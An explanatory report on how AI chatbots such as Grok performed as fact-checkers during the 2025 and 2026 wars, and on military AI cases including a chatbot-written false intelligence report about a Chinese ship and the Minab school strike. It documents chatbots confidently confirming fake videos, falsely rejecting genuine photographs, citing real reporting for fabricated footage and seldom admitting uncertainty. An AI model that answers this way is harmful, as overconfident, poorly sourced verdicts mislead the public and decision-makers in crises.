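Other chatbots had similar trouble. Qureshi and Patel (2025), in *When Lies Outpace Truth*, tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek for Bytes for All, a Pakistani human rights organisation. They asked questions an ordinary user might ask, such as "Did India capture Pakistani pilots?", and used made-up or satirical stories as material. They concluded that these systems can be overwhelmed or manipulated during high-risk events and give biased or incorrect answers. The pilot question is realistic, since worried people often include a rumour's false claim in the question they ask a chatbot.

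### How a chatbot answers a question about breaking news

ChatGPT, Grok and similar products run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous collection of earlier writing. That collection stops at some date, so it contains nothing about a missile that landed an hour ago. To answer a question about that missile, the system has to look up information. The steps vary by product but are roughly as follows.

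1. The software gathers the user's question, the text of the post and, if the product can process them, the pictures. For a video, it may use only a few still frames.
2. The model writes one or more search queries, and a search engine or the platform itself returns web pages and posts.
3. The model composes a reply from the question and the retrieved text, a word or part of a word at a time, choosing at each point among likely continuations.
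4. The software posts the reply, usually with no human review.

No step in this sequence requires anyone to establish where or when a video was filmed, which a human fact-checker would try to do first.

A chatbot's search can fail because there is nothing reliable to find. Prateek Waghre, a technology policy researcher whom Chowdhury interviewed, pointed out that reliable facts often do not exist yet while an event is unfolding. Chatbots do much better once journalists have covered an event thoroughly. Lawfare described a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, in which all the leading chatbots except DeepSeek answered correctly about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. DeepSeek repeated the Chinese government's position.

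When a search finds nothing, a careful chatbot would say that it does not know, but in 2025 many did not. AFP cited a study of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found them generally bad at declining questions they could not answer accurately.

A search can also find the false report itself. On the night of the supposed attack on Karachi port, for example, a chatbot could have found several Indian television channels that seemed to confirm it. Chatbots can still repeat a false report days later. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared online, and six repeated it as fact. The Grok and Perplexity accounts that answer questions on X also called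 it true.

Pictures are a separate problem. Human fact-checkers usually start with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of the same picture. A chatbot without such a tool can only work from what the picture appears to show, and pictures of different burning airports can look much alike. Checking for signs of manipulation does not help when the footage is real and only the caption is false. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 49 fact-checking organisations in which real images with false captions were the most common kind of visual misinformation in 2026, ahead of both manipulated and AI-generated images.

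Specialised tools do better with mismatched captions. Jaidka and colleagues worked with a system called Sniffer, which compares a picture with its caption and then looks for outside evidence about both. On a standard set of news photographs with matched and mismatched captions, it classified 88.4 per cent correctly. The general-purpose model underneath it scored 47.4 per cent without the special training, no better than chance.

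General chatbots can still be useful for finding leads. *From London to Java* describes how fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact used ChatGPT to trace a viral video. The coordinates ChatGPT gave led them to an Indonesian school that appeared in a similar clip, but not in the one they were investigating. They noticed the difference because they checked every answer.

Most users have less reason to check, especially when the answer sounds confident. AFP reported that Grok called an AI-made video of a giant anaconda in the Amazon "genuine" and cited scientific expeditions, and that many users then offered the reply as proof. A language model can write a fluent, specific paragraph with or without strong evidence, so the style of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy.

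Finally, the same question can get different answers. A model usually has some randomness in its choice of words, and small differences early in a reply can change the conclusion. A chatbot's accuracy also depends partly on how the user phrases the question, the analyst Tal Hagin told PolitiFact's Loreben Tuquero.

### The fake airport video of June 2025

During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, researchers could watch Grok answer the same question hundreds of times. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June. Grok published about 450,000 posts in those four days, and another AI model classed nearly 130,000 of them as being about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation or fact-checking.

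One AI-made video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion near Tel Aviv, got more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. When he asked Grok himself, it contradicted him. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times and received 312 replies.

Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31 per cent of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Counting replies that accepted the damage but placed it at another airport, the figure was 34 per cent. Confirmations and denials sometimes appeared within the same minute. Some replies said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

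Grok's answers improved once the note appeared. It began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though a few replies still called the footage real. Grok did not need to analyze the video any better, because a person had already identified it as fake in the note.

Before the note appeared, a user who asked Grok about the video had about one chance in three of getting a false confirmation. Someone who wanted the video to be real could also keep asking until Grok agreed and share only that reply. The hundreds of replies would have been quite informative taken together, since about two-thirds were right, but nobody on X saw them together.

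Several Grok replies labelled a second AI-made video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, as real and cited accurate CBS News, Newsweek and CNN reports of Iran's missile attack on Israel. Those reports confirmed the attack but not the video. Grok's reply about the Chaudhry deepfake had the same flaw, since Pakistan's army really was holding briefings that week. Someone who ties a fake video to a real event can therefore make accurate reporting appear to support it.

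Grok did better with a rumour without pictures. A post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, and more than four million people saw it. DFRLab read more than 170 of Grok's replies and found that Grok consistently called the claim unverifiable.

### How often the answers were right

The largest study of these requests, *@Grok Is This True?*, compares chatbots with professional fact-checkers. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered English-language posts from February to September 2025 that asked Grok or Perplexity to check something on X, and had professionals rate a sample of them. They revised the study later in the year with a larger sample, and Wack and Warren, who research online misinformation, report the newer figures in their own paper.

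| | Version of February 2026 | Version of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to Grok and Perplexity | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that professionals also rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The last row shows that the fact-checkers disagreed with one another about 40 per cent of the time on the same posts, so the third row can't be read as an error rate of more than 40 per cent. Many posts mix true and false statements, or are true but misleading, and careful people will rate them differently. By the revised figures, Grok disagreed with a professional almost exactly as often as a second professional did.

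In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts that both had checked. For 13.6 per cent, one answered "true" and the other "false".

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled a random tenth of the replies on X that tagged Grok with a phrase such as "is this true" in January and February 2026, which gave them 47,899 requests. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts users asked about and rated 51.4 per cent of them true. The share for posts about war and geopolitics was 50.8 per cent.

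To check Grok's verdicts, Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search model judge 600 of the cases. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was always right, about one in six of Grok's confirmations and one in five of its rejections were wrong. But Perplexity also makes mistakes, and two systems that search the same web can make the same ones, so these figures are only a rough guide.

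Grok seldom refused to answer. It declined to judge 2.1 per cent of the posts for which Wack and Warren had a reply, and gave a mixed or non-committal answer on 20 per cent. Only 30.4 per cent of the replies named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, and nearly one in ten offered no evidence, so users often had no specific source to check.

NewsGuard's audits used a harder test, because its staff chose claims they already knew to be false. The technology news site The Decoder published the August 2025 results, in which Anthropic's Claude repeated the false claims in 10 per cent of cases, Gemini in about 17 per cent, ChatGPT in 40 per cent and Perplexity in about 47 per cent. Perplexity's rate a year earlier was zero. These results are now more than a year old, and companies update the models often. They are useful today mainly as evidence that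 products differ widely and, in Perplexity's case, that a newer version of a chatbot is not always more reliable.

### Real photographs rejected as old

The errors of May 2025 were mostly false confirmations. In a well-documented case in late July, Grok instead wrongly rejected a genuine photograph of a young girl begging for food in Gaza. It told a user that the picture dated from 10 August 2014 and showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group near Mount Sinjar, in Iraq. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the picture to the Associated Press, whose photographer Abdel Kareem Hana had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. The agency's records gave the time and place, and another of its pictures showed the same girl from a different angle.

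The precise date made Grok's answer more persuasive, and the error may have come from a resemblance between photos. AAP FactCheck's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* found that Reuters photographers had taken pictures of Yazidi refugees in 2014, including one of a girl who looked vaguely like the girl in Gaza, but none was the same picture. An academic AAP interviewed thought Grok could reproduce the typical phrases of a fact-check without doing the checking.

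Grok made a similar mistake about a photograph of a malnourished child in Gaza that the American senator Bernie Sanders had posted, saying it was taken in Yemen in 2016. DW found that in both cases many users repeated the wrong answer and dismissed the picture as misinformation. Some went further and used the error to play down accurate reports of hunger in Gaza.

People also make this mistake without a chatbot. In March 2026 Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, reported that an X user had wrongly told the journalist Rajdeep Sardesai that a photograph of freshly dug graves in Iran came from Indonesia during the COVID-19 pandemic. So many people had passed off old footage as new in 2025 that it had become natural to suspect a picture was old.

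X has hardly any way of correcting false rejections, though it can correct false confirmations. Community Notes contributors can write notes that vouch for a post, but the system never shows these to the public. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes on the posts in their sample. They also cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles, which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news. If roughly half of the war posts that users question are accurate, as Grok's own verdicts suggest, a user who treats every dramatic report from a crisis as fake will be wrong about as often as one who believes them all.

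### How fast the answers come and how many people see them

Grok's main advantage is speed. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges between 7 March and 28 May 2025, which included the four days of fighting. The typical reply came 2.68 minutes after the request. By early 2026, the typical delay was 59 seconds, according to Wack and Warren. A Community Note that other users had rated helpful typically appeared 21 hours after the original post.

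Users were slower to ask than Grok was to answer, typically requesting verification six hours after a post appeared, when many people would already have seen it. But among posts that eventually received a helpful note, someone had asked Grok first in 85.7 per cent of cases. Grok's answer would have been the only one attached to such a post for most of a fast-moving night.

The median reply had only 44 views and no likes, and Bobek and colleagues describe Grok as more of a private resource than a public correction. Users asked it to verify something in only 17.8 per cent of requests. About one request in sixteen was in Hindi, and nearly one exchange in ten touched on war.

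Given these figures, an ordinary wrong answer from Grok is unlikely to influence public opinion in a crisis unless people copy and repeat it, as they did with the Gaza photographs, or it appears under a post with millions of views. The study covers only public exchanges on X, and questions that people ask ChatGPT or Gemini in private leave no public record.

Grok may also be weakening the human checks that its better answers depend on. In a working paper covered by Indicator, a publication on online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch on X to estimate how many people would have taken part in Community Notes without it. Over the next three months, requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell short of that estimate. The timing fits, but the comparison cannot rule out other causes. With fewer notes, Grok would have fewer chances to correct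 itself as it did over the airport video.

### What the answers do to people's beliefs

A chatbot's wrong answer matters only if someone believes it, and experiments disagree about how much AI fact-checks change people's beliefs. In an early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed Americans political headlines, some with a fact-check written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it had said it was unsure.

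Renault and colleagues found a larger benefit with newer systems. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The researchers did not test the effect of national loyalty, which would probably matter at least as much as party loyalty in a crisis between India and Pakistan.

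The two findings are compatible. People respond to an AI verdict, so a chatbot that is usually right will help them on balance, but its mistakes will mislead some of them. The average result from an experiment on American politics does not necessarily apply to the first night of a war, when a chatbot is likely to be wrong more often.

An experiment by Jaidka and colleagues is more directly relevant because its roughly 2,200 participants came from India as well as the United States and Singapore. It used real photographs with false captions. One group received no correction, one received links, one read a written explanation, and one talked with a chatbot that asked questions about the picture, caption, source and evidence before giving a verdict.

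Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group had improved most at telling true items from false, though only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. All three kinds of help made people less willing to share false claims. A week later the researchers tested everyone again without help, and the advantage had gone. The chatbot group had declined relative to the group that received nothing, most sharply in India and Singapore. In India the decline extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed.

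Jaidka and colleagues think people may trust the chatbot's verdict without learning how to check a picture themselves. They cite an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India. Participants who received political information through a chatbot felt more confident than those who read the same content as a list, but were worse at spotting misinformation.

In a four-day conflict, the immediate gain matters more than the later loss. But people who relied on a chatbot in one crisis would probably be no better prepared for the next. The chatbot in the experiment was also designed for false captions and led people through five steps. Someone who asks Grok whether a video is real usually gets a single reply.

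### Tests from 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced a new wave of fabricated and misattributed footage. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026), published a month into the war by ASL19, which runs the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reviewed Grok's answers about the conflict. It found that Grok had given wrong times and places for footage, confused real material with AI-made material, and changed its answers with the wording or language of the question. These are the same kinds of error as in 2025. An Indian and a Pakistani who asked about the same video in Hindi and in Urdu might therefore receive opposite answers, and each could suspect the other of lying.

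ASL19 took a more favourable view in September in a second analysis, *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covered only replies in which Grok cited Factnameh. There were three such replies on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire of 8 April, Grok had cited the service 560 times, in 17 languages, often to give an accurate answer about a disputed picture. The analysis gives no information about the questions for which Grok found no fact-check, and ASL19 has an interest in showing that its work is useful to AI companies.

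Other research supports the idea that professional fact-checks help. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that access to a curated database of evidence was the most promising way to improve the commercial models studied. Most of the claims in the study were older than the test, so the models might do worse on breaking news. Some fact-checkers, however, are keeping AI systems away from their work. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6 per cent of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6 per cent did not know whether they did.

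Chatbots can still give misinformation after fact-checkers publish a correction. In August 2026 the charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims, including some about wars, before and after its staff had written about them. Multiple models gave misinformation both times. Full Fact's undated *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* reports that Grok accepted a false caption saying that footage of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed Tel Aviv, and insisted that a real photograph of the same fire was AI-made.

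The most encouraging recent result comes from *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), which describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A chatbot may therefore be better than a search engine for checking well-established state propaganda.

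That result is consistent with Full Fact's, because a story that a government has been promoting usually has a trail of reporting and rebuttal for a chatbot to find, whereas a new video from a burning air base has little or none. The NPR test left out falsehoods that India and Pakistan spread about each other. Because the testers built their questions from false stories, the test did not measure how often the chatbots would dismiss a true one.

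## The Chinese ship report and the Minab school strike, 2026

A wrong answer from Grok on X mostly affects the public channel. In 2026 journalists described two cases in which AI was part of the official channel of a nuclear-armed state, the United States. In one, an analyst used a chatbot to produce a false report about a Chinese ship, and American forces prepared to board it. In the other, American missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, during a campaign in which AI helped choose targets.

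Both cases are relevant to India and Pakistan, although neither country was involved, because their leaders also depend on analysts and target lists. The cases are also useful because outsiders seldom learn this much about how a mistake got past a military's own checks.

### The report about the ship

CNN revealed the ship case on 18 September 2026. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), officers across the US military had received an intelligence report that spring, during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

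The report's author was an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters for American special forces, according to the CNN passages in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intelligence from intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

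Commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding.

The claim probably looked more solid after each step. A finding based on both public records and intercepts seems to have two sources, but here the chatbot had inferred the link between them. The standard format then made the inference look like a trained analyst's judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may explain why the analyst believed the chatbot. It doesn't explain why officers started planning, because they seem not to have known that a machine was involved. They trusted a colleague's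 report and so falsely confirmed the claim without consulting any AI themselves.

### How much of the ship story is certain

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, all of whom described the plan to intercept the ship. In the long extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them described the boarding party, and one of those two and a third source described the aircraft. Only one source said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", the two phrases that made the headlines.

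Many other outlets carried the story within days, but they were repeating CNN, so their agreement adds no evidence. At least one introduced an error. The Jerusalem Post reported in *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but CNN reported that the analyst had written the report.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story, and both it and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment to CNN. A defence official later told the Daily Beast (Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and does not discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". That policy would apply whether or not the story was true, so the answer reveals little. Some of CNN's sources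 were clearly unhappy with the Pentagon's rush to adopt AI, which gave them a reason to tell the story dramatically.

CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or built by the government. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The chatbot's origin matters because models vary widely in reliability, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* identifies older, lower-end chatbots as the most likely to produce false results.

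CNN also could not find out what the ship was carrying. A human analyst might have made the same mistake if the cargo was industrial equipment that a nuclear programme could use, but if it was furniture, the chatbot's error was much cruder. According to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP dispatch in The Straits Times, CNN's report did not give the ship's destination either.

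Nobody has said who ordered the closer look, or why. If the rules required someone to examine the evidence before a boarding, the system worked, though very late. If one officer happened to have doubts, the operation was stopped by luck.

### Would a boarding have started a war?

The source who spoke of war may have been right about the danger, but an earlier case of false intelligence, which didn't involve a chatbot, ended more calmly. In 1993 American officials accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a stand-off of several weeks, inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched the cargo and found none. China was furious, but neither side fired.

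The 2026 plan was riskier than the *Yinhe* inspection, which took place in port with China's agreement. In 2026, armed Americans were preparing to board a ship during a regional war. If the crew had resisted, or a Chinese warship had been nearby, people could have died over a cargo that did not exist. A nuclear exchange would still have been many decisions away, and leaders in Washington and Beijing could have stopped the escalation at any of them.

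Such tools had only recently become widely available to analysts. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", which aimed to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at every level of secrecy. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking the output.

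Officials make a serious case for moving quickly, arguing that the United States must not be slower than China in a war. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a symposium in Honolulu that fast, shared intelligence had made it possible to rescue a downed F-15 pilot from behind enemy lines in April. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, he also worried about whether commanders could trust their data, and said the government was working to protect it from attacks by hostile AI agents. The error in the ship case arose without enemy tampering, after an American analyst with access to real intercepts asked an ordinary question.

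### How American forces came to strike the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren, according to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Other tallies differ somewhat, but most of those killed were children.

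The strike followed from an old mistake in an American military database, which listed the building as an Iranian naval facility although it was a school by the time of the war. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the information never reached commanders. This account comes from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Officials reviewed the building several times over the following years without correcting the entry, and the images they used were seven years old, according to The New York Times.

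The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Old data had also been a problem in Syria, where American target data in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

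According to Military Times, sources who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had produced the coordinates for the strike using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The inquiries then centered on whether any human had verified the target.

Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike. In an optional step called target vetting, specialists check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Either the commanders skipped it, or the specialists vetted the school and missed the error.

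### What part AI played at Minab

Many people blamed AI at first, and they had some reason to. Palantir, an American data company, had built Anthropic's model Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to select targets. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), American forces used Anthropic's tools in the attack within hours of President Trump declaring that the government would stop using them. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) explains that the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic because the company would not remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Claude was therefore already in the news when the school was hit.

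The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Military Times, citing The Washington Post, credits the software with hundreds of coordinates on a day when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans had approved the strike.

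Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Semafor that humans were at fault (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The evidence about the database supports them. It is unclear whether Maven suggested the school at all, and if it did, it used a database entry that had been wrong for years. A careful human planner with the same entry and the same old images could easily have chosen the building too.

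American planners had made a very similar mistake long before Maven. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners thought the building was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

Even if AI did not cause the original error, it may still have contributed to the strike. Reviewers had more than 86 seconds to consider the school, the average interval at a thousand targets a day, because many people work on targets at once and Central Command had done some of its reviewing beforehand. But software that finds targets faster makes more work for the people who check them, and a Wall Street Journal report warned that the Pentagon had underfunded human review of lethal decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran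 the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying profession, for which he could barely find recruits as early as 2017.

AI might therefore have contributed to the deaths in Minab without making a mistake, by increasing the number of strikes faster than the military increased the number of people able to question them. This is plausible but unproven. To test it, investigators would need to know how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target, and whether planners would have struck it on the first day without the software.

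### Why officials caught the false report and missed the school

The American government could have found the truth in time in both cases. Officials needed only to examine the evidence behind the ship report, and the note about Minab had been in a government system for seven years. Because the ship report was new and extraordinary and concerned one vessel belonging to a nuclear-armed rival, an officer about to send armed men aboard had every reason to ask how anyone knew what was in the hold. But the entry for the Minab building was old and routine, one of more than a thousand targets, and nothing about it would have made a reviewer suspicious.

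Boarding a ship takes preparation, which also gave officials time, and they used the last of it to check the report. In a South Asian crisis, a false report of an incoming missile would be just as alarming, but a commander might have only a few minutes to ask where it came from. An outdated entry in a target list might do damage that is harder to notice. If India had listed a Pakistani building as an ordinary depot, and Pakistan had since begun to store equipment for its nuclear forces there, India could hit part of Pakistan's deterrent without knowing it. Choosing carefully between targets on the list would not prevent this.

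Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that the military could avoid another strike like Minab by connecting its databases and using more AI. Software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and alert a person when the two disagreed. That might well have saved the school. The ship case calls for caution because a chatbot combined information from separate sources and drew a false conclusion. An alert asking a person to look again is much safer than a finished report, because a false alert wastes some time but officers may act on a false report.

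### Real graves dismissed as AI-made

A few days after the strike, during the funerals in Minab, Iran's foreign minister shared a picture of the many small graves dug for the children. Later verification confirmed that the picture was authentic, but some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad had quickly called it AI-generated.

The accusers whom Alimardani and Rigot describe were people, not chatbots or detection tools. But AI made the accusation easier, because it is now enough to say that a machine made the picture. Ten years ago, a sceptic would have had to explain who dug the graves or where else the picture was taken.

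The critics also had reason to distrust the man who posted it. Iran's government has long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. During the war of June 2025, many Iranians assumed that the government was exaggerating or inventing the death toll from American and Israeli strikes, until they saw the consequences themselves. When a government has often lied, people may not believe it even when it tells the truth. The people harmed by this are usually not officials, as after Minab, when bereaved parents had to prove that their children were dead.

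False rejections can also put people in physical danger. In June 2025, during a communications blackout, Israel sent evacuation notices to residents of Tehran. Some were vague or inaccurate, and some came in the middle of the night. Fabricated emergency alerts circulated at the same time, so people had to guess which warnings were real. Anyone who dismissed a genuine one might have stayed in a building that was about to be bombed.

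A small flaw can be enough to make people think a real image is AI-generated. Saeed Ismail, a young man raising money online to feed his family in Gaza, spent hours defending himself against claims that he was an AI creation. People made these claims because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Factories often print misspelled English on cheap textiles, but people have learned to take garbled text as a sign of an AI image.

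It's hard to say how much the denials about Minab mattered. Alimardani and Rigot do not estimate how many people believed them. The denials don't seem to have slowed the official inquiry, since within weeks American investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible. The US government had its own records of where its missiles had gone and did not need the photograph to find out who was responsible.

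Ordinary people have no such records, and their disbelief could matter more in a crisis between India and Pakistan. In May 2025, Pakistan reported deaths of children that India did not acknowledge. Any Indians who mistook genuine photographs of dead children for AI fakes would have had little reason to expect Pakistani retaliation and would probably have seen it as an unprovoked attack.

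## How far leaders and officers rely on AI

Officers in India or Pakistan could one day act on a report that a chatbot had helped to write, as the Americans nearly did in the Chinese ship case. The Indian Army has openly discussed the AI tools it used in May 2025, though nearly all the detail comes from the people who ran them. Researchers have also tested how soldiers and civilians respond when a machine gives them wrong advice. Neither body of evidence covers prime ministers, who probably encounter AI output most often as a sentence in a briefing that someone else has prepared. A careful leader can partly calculate how much such a sentence should change their mind.

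### What India and Pakistan are known to use

On 6 October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni told journalists in New Delhi how the army had used AI in Operation Sindoor, India's campaign that May. He had run the army's information systems during the fighting. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, the army combined 23 software applications to give commanders a picture of the battlefield and assess strike damage. One collates and analyses electronic intelligence, and another, Trinetra, works with the army's battlefield surveillance system, Project Sanjay. A weather tool forecast wind and other conditions 48 hours ahead, which helped gunners aim long-range artillery. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* adds that commanders saw feeds from drones, radars and satellites on a single screen.

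Sahni said the army had fed the software 26 years of data on Pakistani military movements, and that this, combined with live feeds, showed with 94 per cent accuracy where a gun or missile unit would be.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what he counted. If 94 of every 100 positions the software flagged held a gun, the army wasted few shells, but the software might still have missed most of the guns. If it found 94 of every 100 guns, it might also have flagged hundreds of empty fields. The Tribune's headline made the claim sound more like a hit rate. Satellite images can't settle the matter, because the strikes they confirm were mostly on air bases, which can be found without AI.

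Sahni also said that the army had kept a "human in the loop", meaning that a person took part in each decision. The American forces that hit the school in Minab also had people in the loop. When a journalist asked whether the Indian army relied too much on AI, Sahni answered that it was adopting the technology in phases and under human control.

Other Indian statements are vaguer. PIB, the government's press office, credited the armed forces in May 2025 with "real-time threat identification, assessment, and interception", which a good network of radars and command posts could achieve without AI. Sahni reported a 1,200 per cent increase in users of the army's digital systems but gave no starting number. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he said that the tools were not aimed at any one country and that the army expected its own large language model to be working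 within six months.

In October 2026 the armed forces made a broader agreement. Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff, which coordinates the army, navy and air force, signed a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam, an Indian company that builds language models. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) reports that the work will cover decision support, finding targets and combining data from many sensors, with people keeping control of operational decisions. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) also lists research, training and knowledge management. The memorandum sets out plans and does not show that officers already use these tools. Because all three services will have access to the same underlying models, an army analyst and a naval analyst using them to check the same video could get the same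 wrong answer.

India has been more open about its use of AI, but Pakistan may not use less. The Pakistan Air Force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. In their 2025 SIPRI paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer count Pakistan among the nine nuclear-armed states investing in military AI. It is much less clear what Pakistani commanders saw on their screens in May 2025, or whether any of them acted on it.

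### How people respond to wrong advice

People can trust a machine's advice too much (automation bias) or reject good advice because a machine gave it (algorithm aversion).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large test of how far people rely on AI. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan but not India or Pakistan, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten test rounds. After most answers, an adviser gave an opinion and participants could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether it was right.

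In Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these rates measure reliance on AI, not error. Few people had also used a chatbot when they ran the survey.

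In May 2025 the same two researchers and a colleague repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university. The comparison below uses only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the answer from the picture.

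| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
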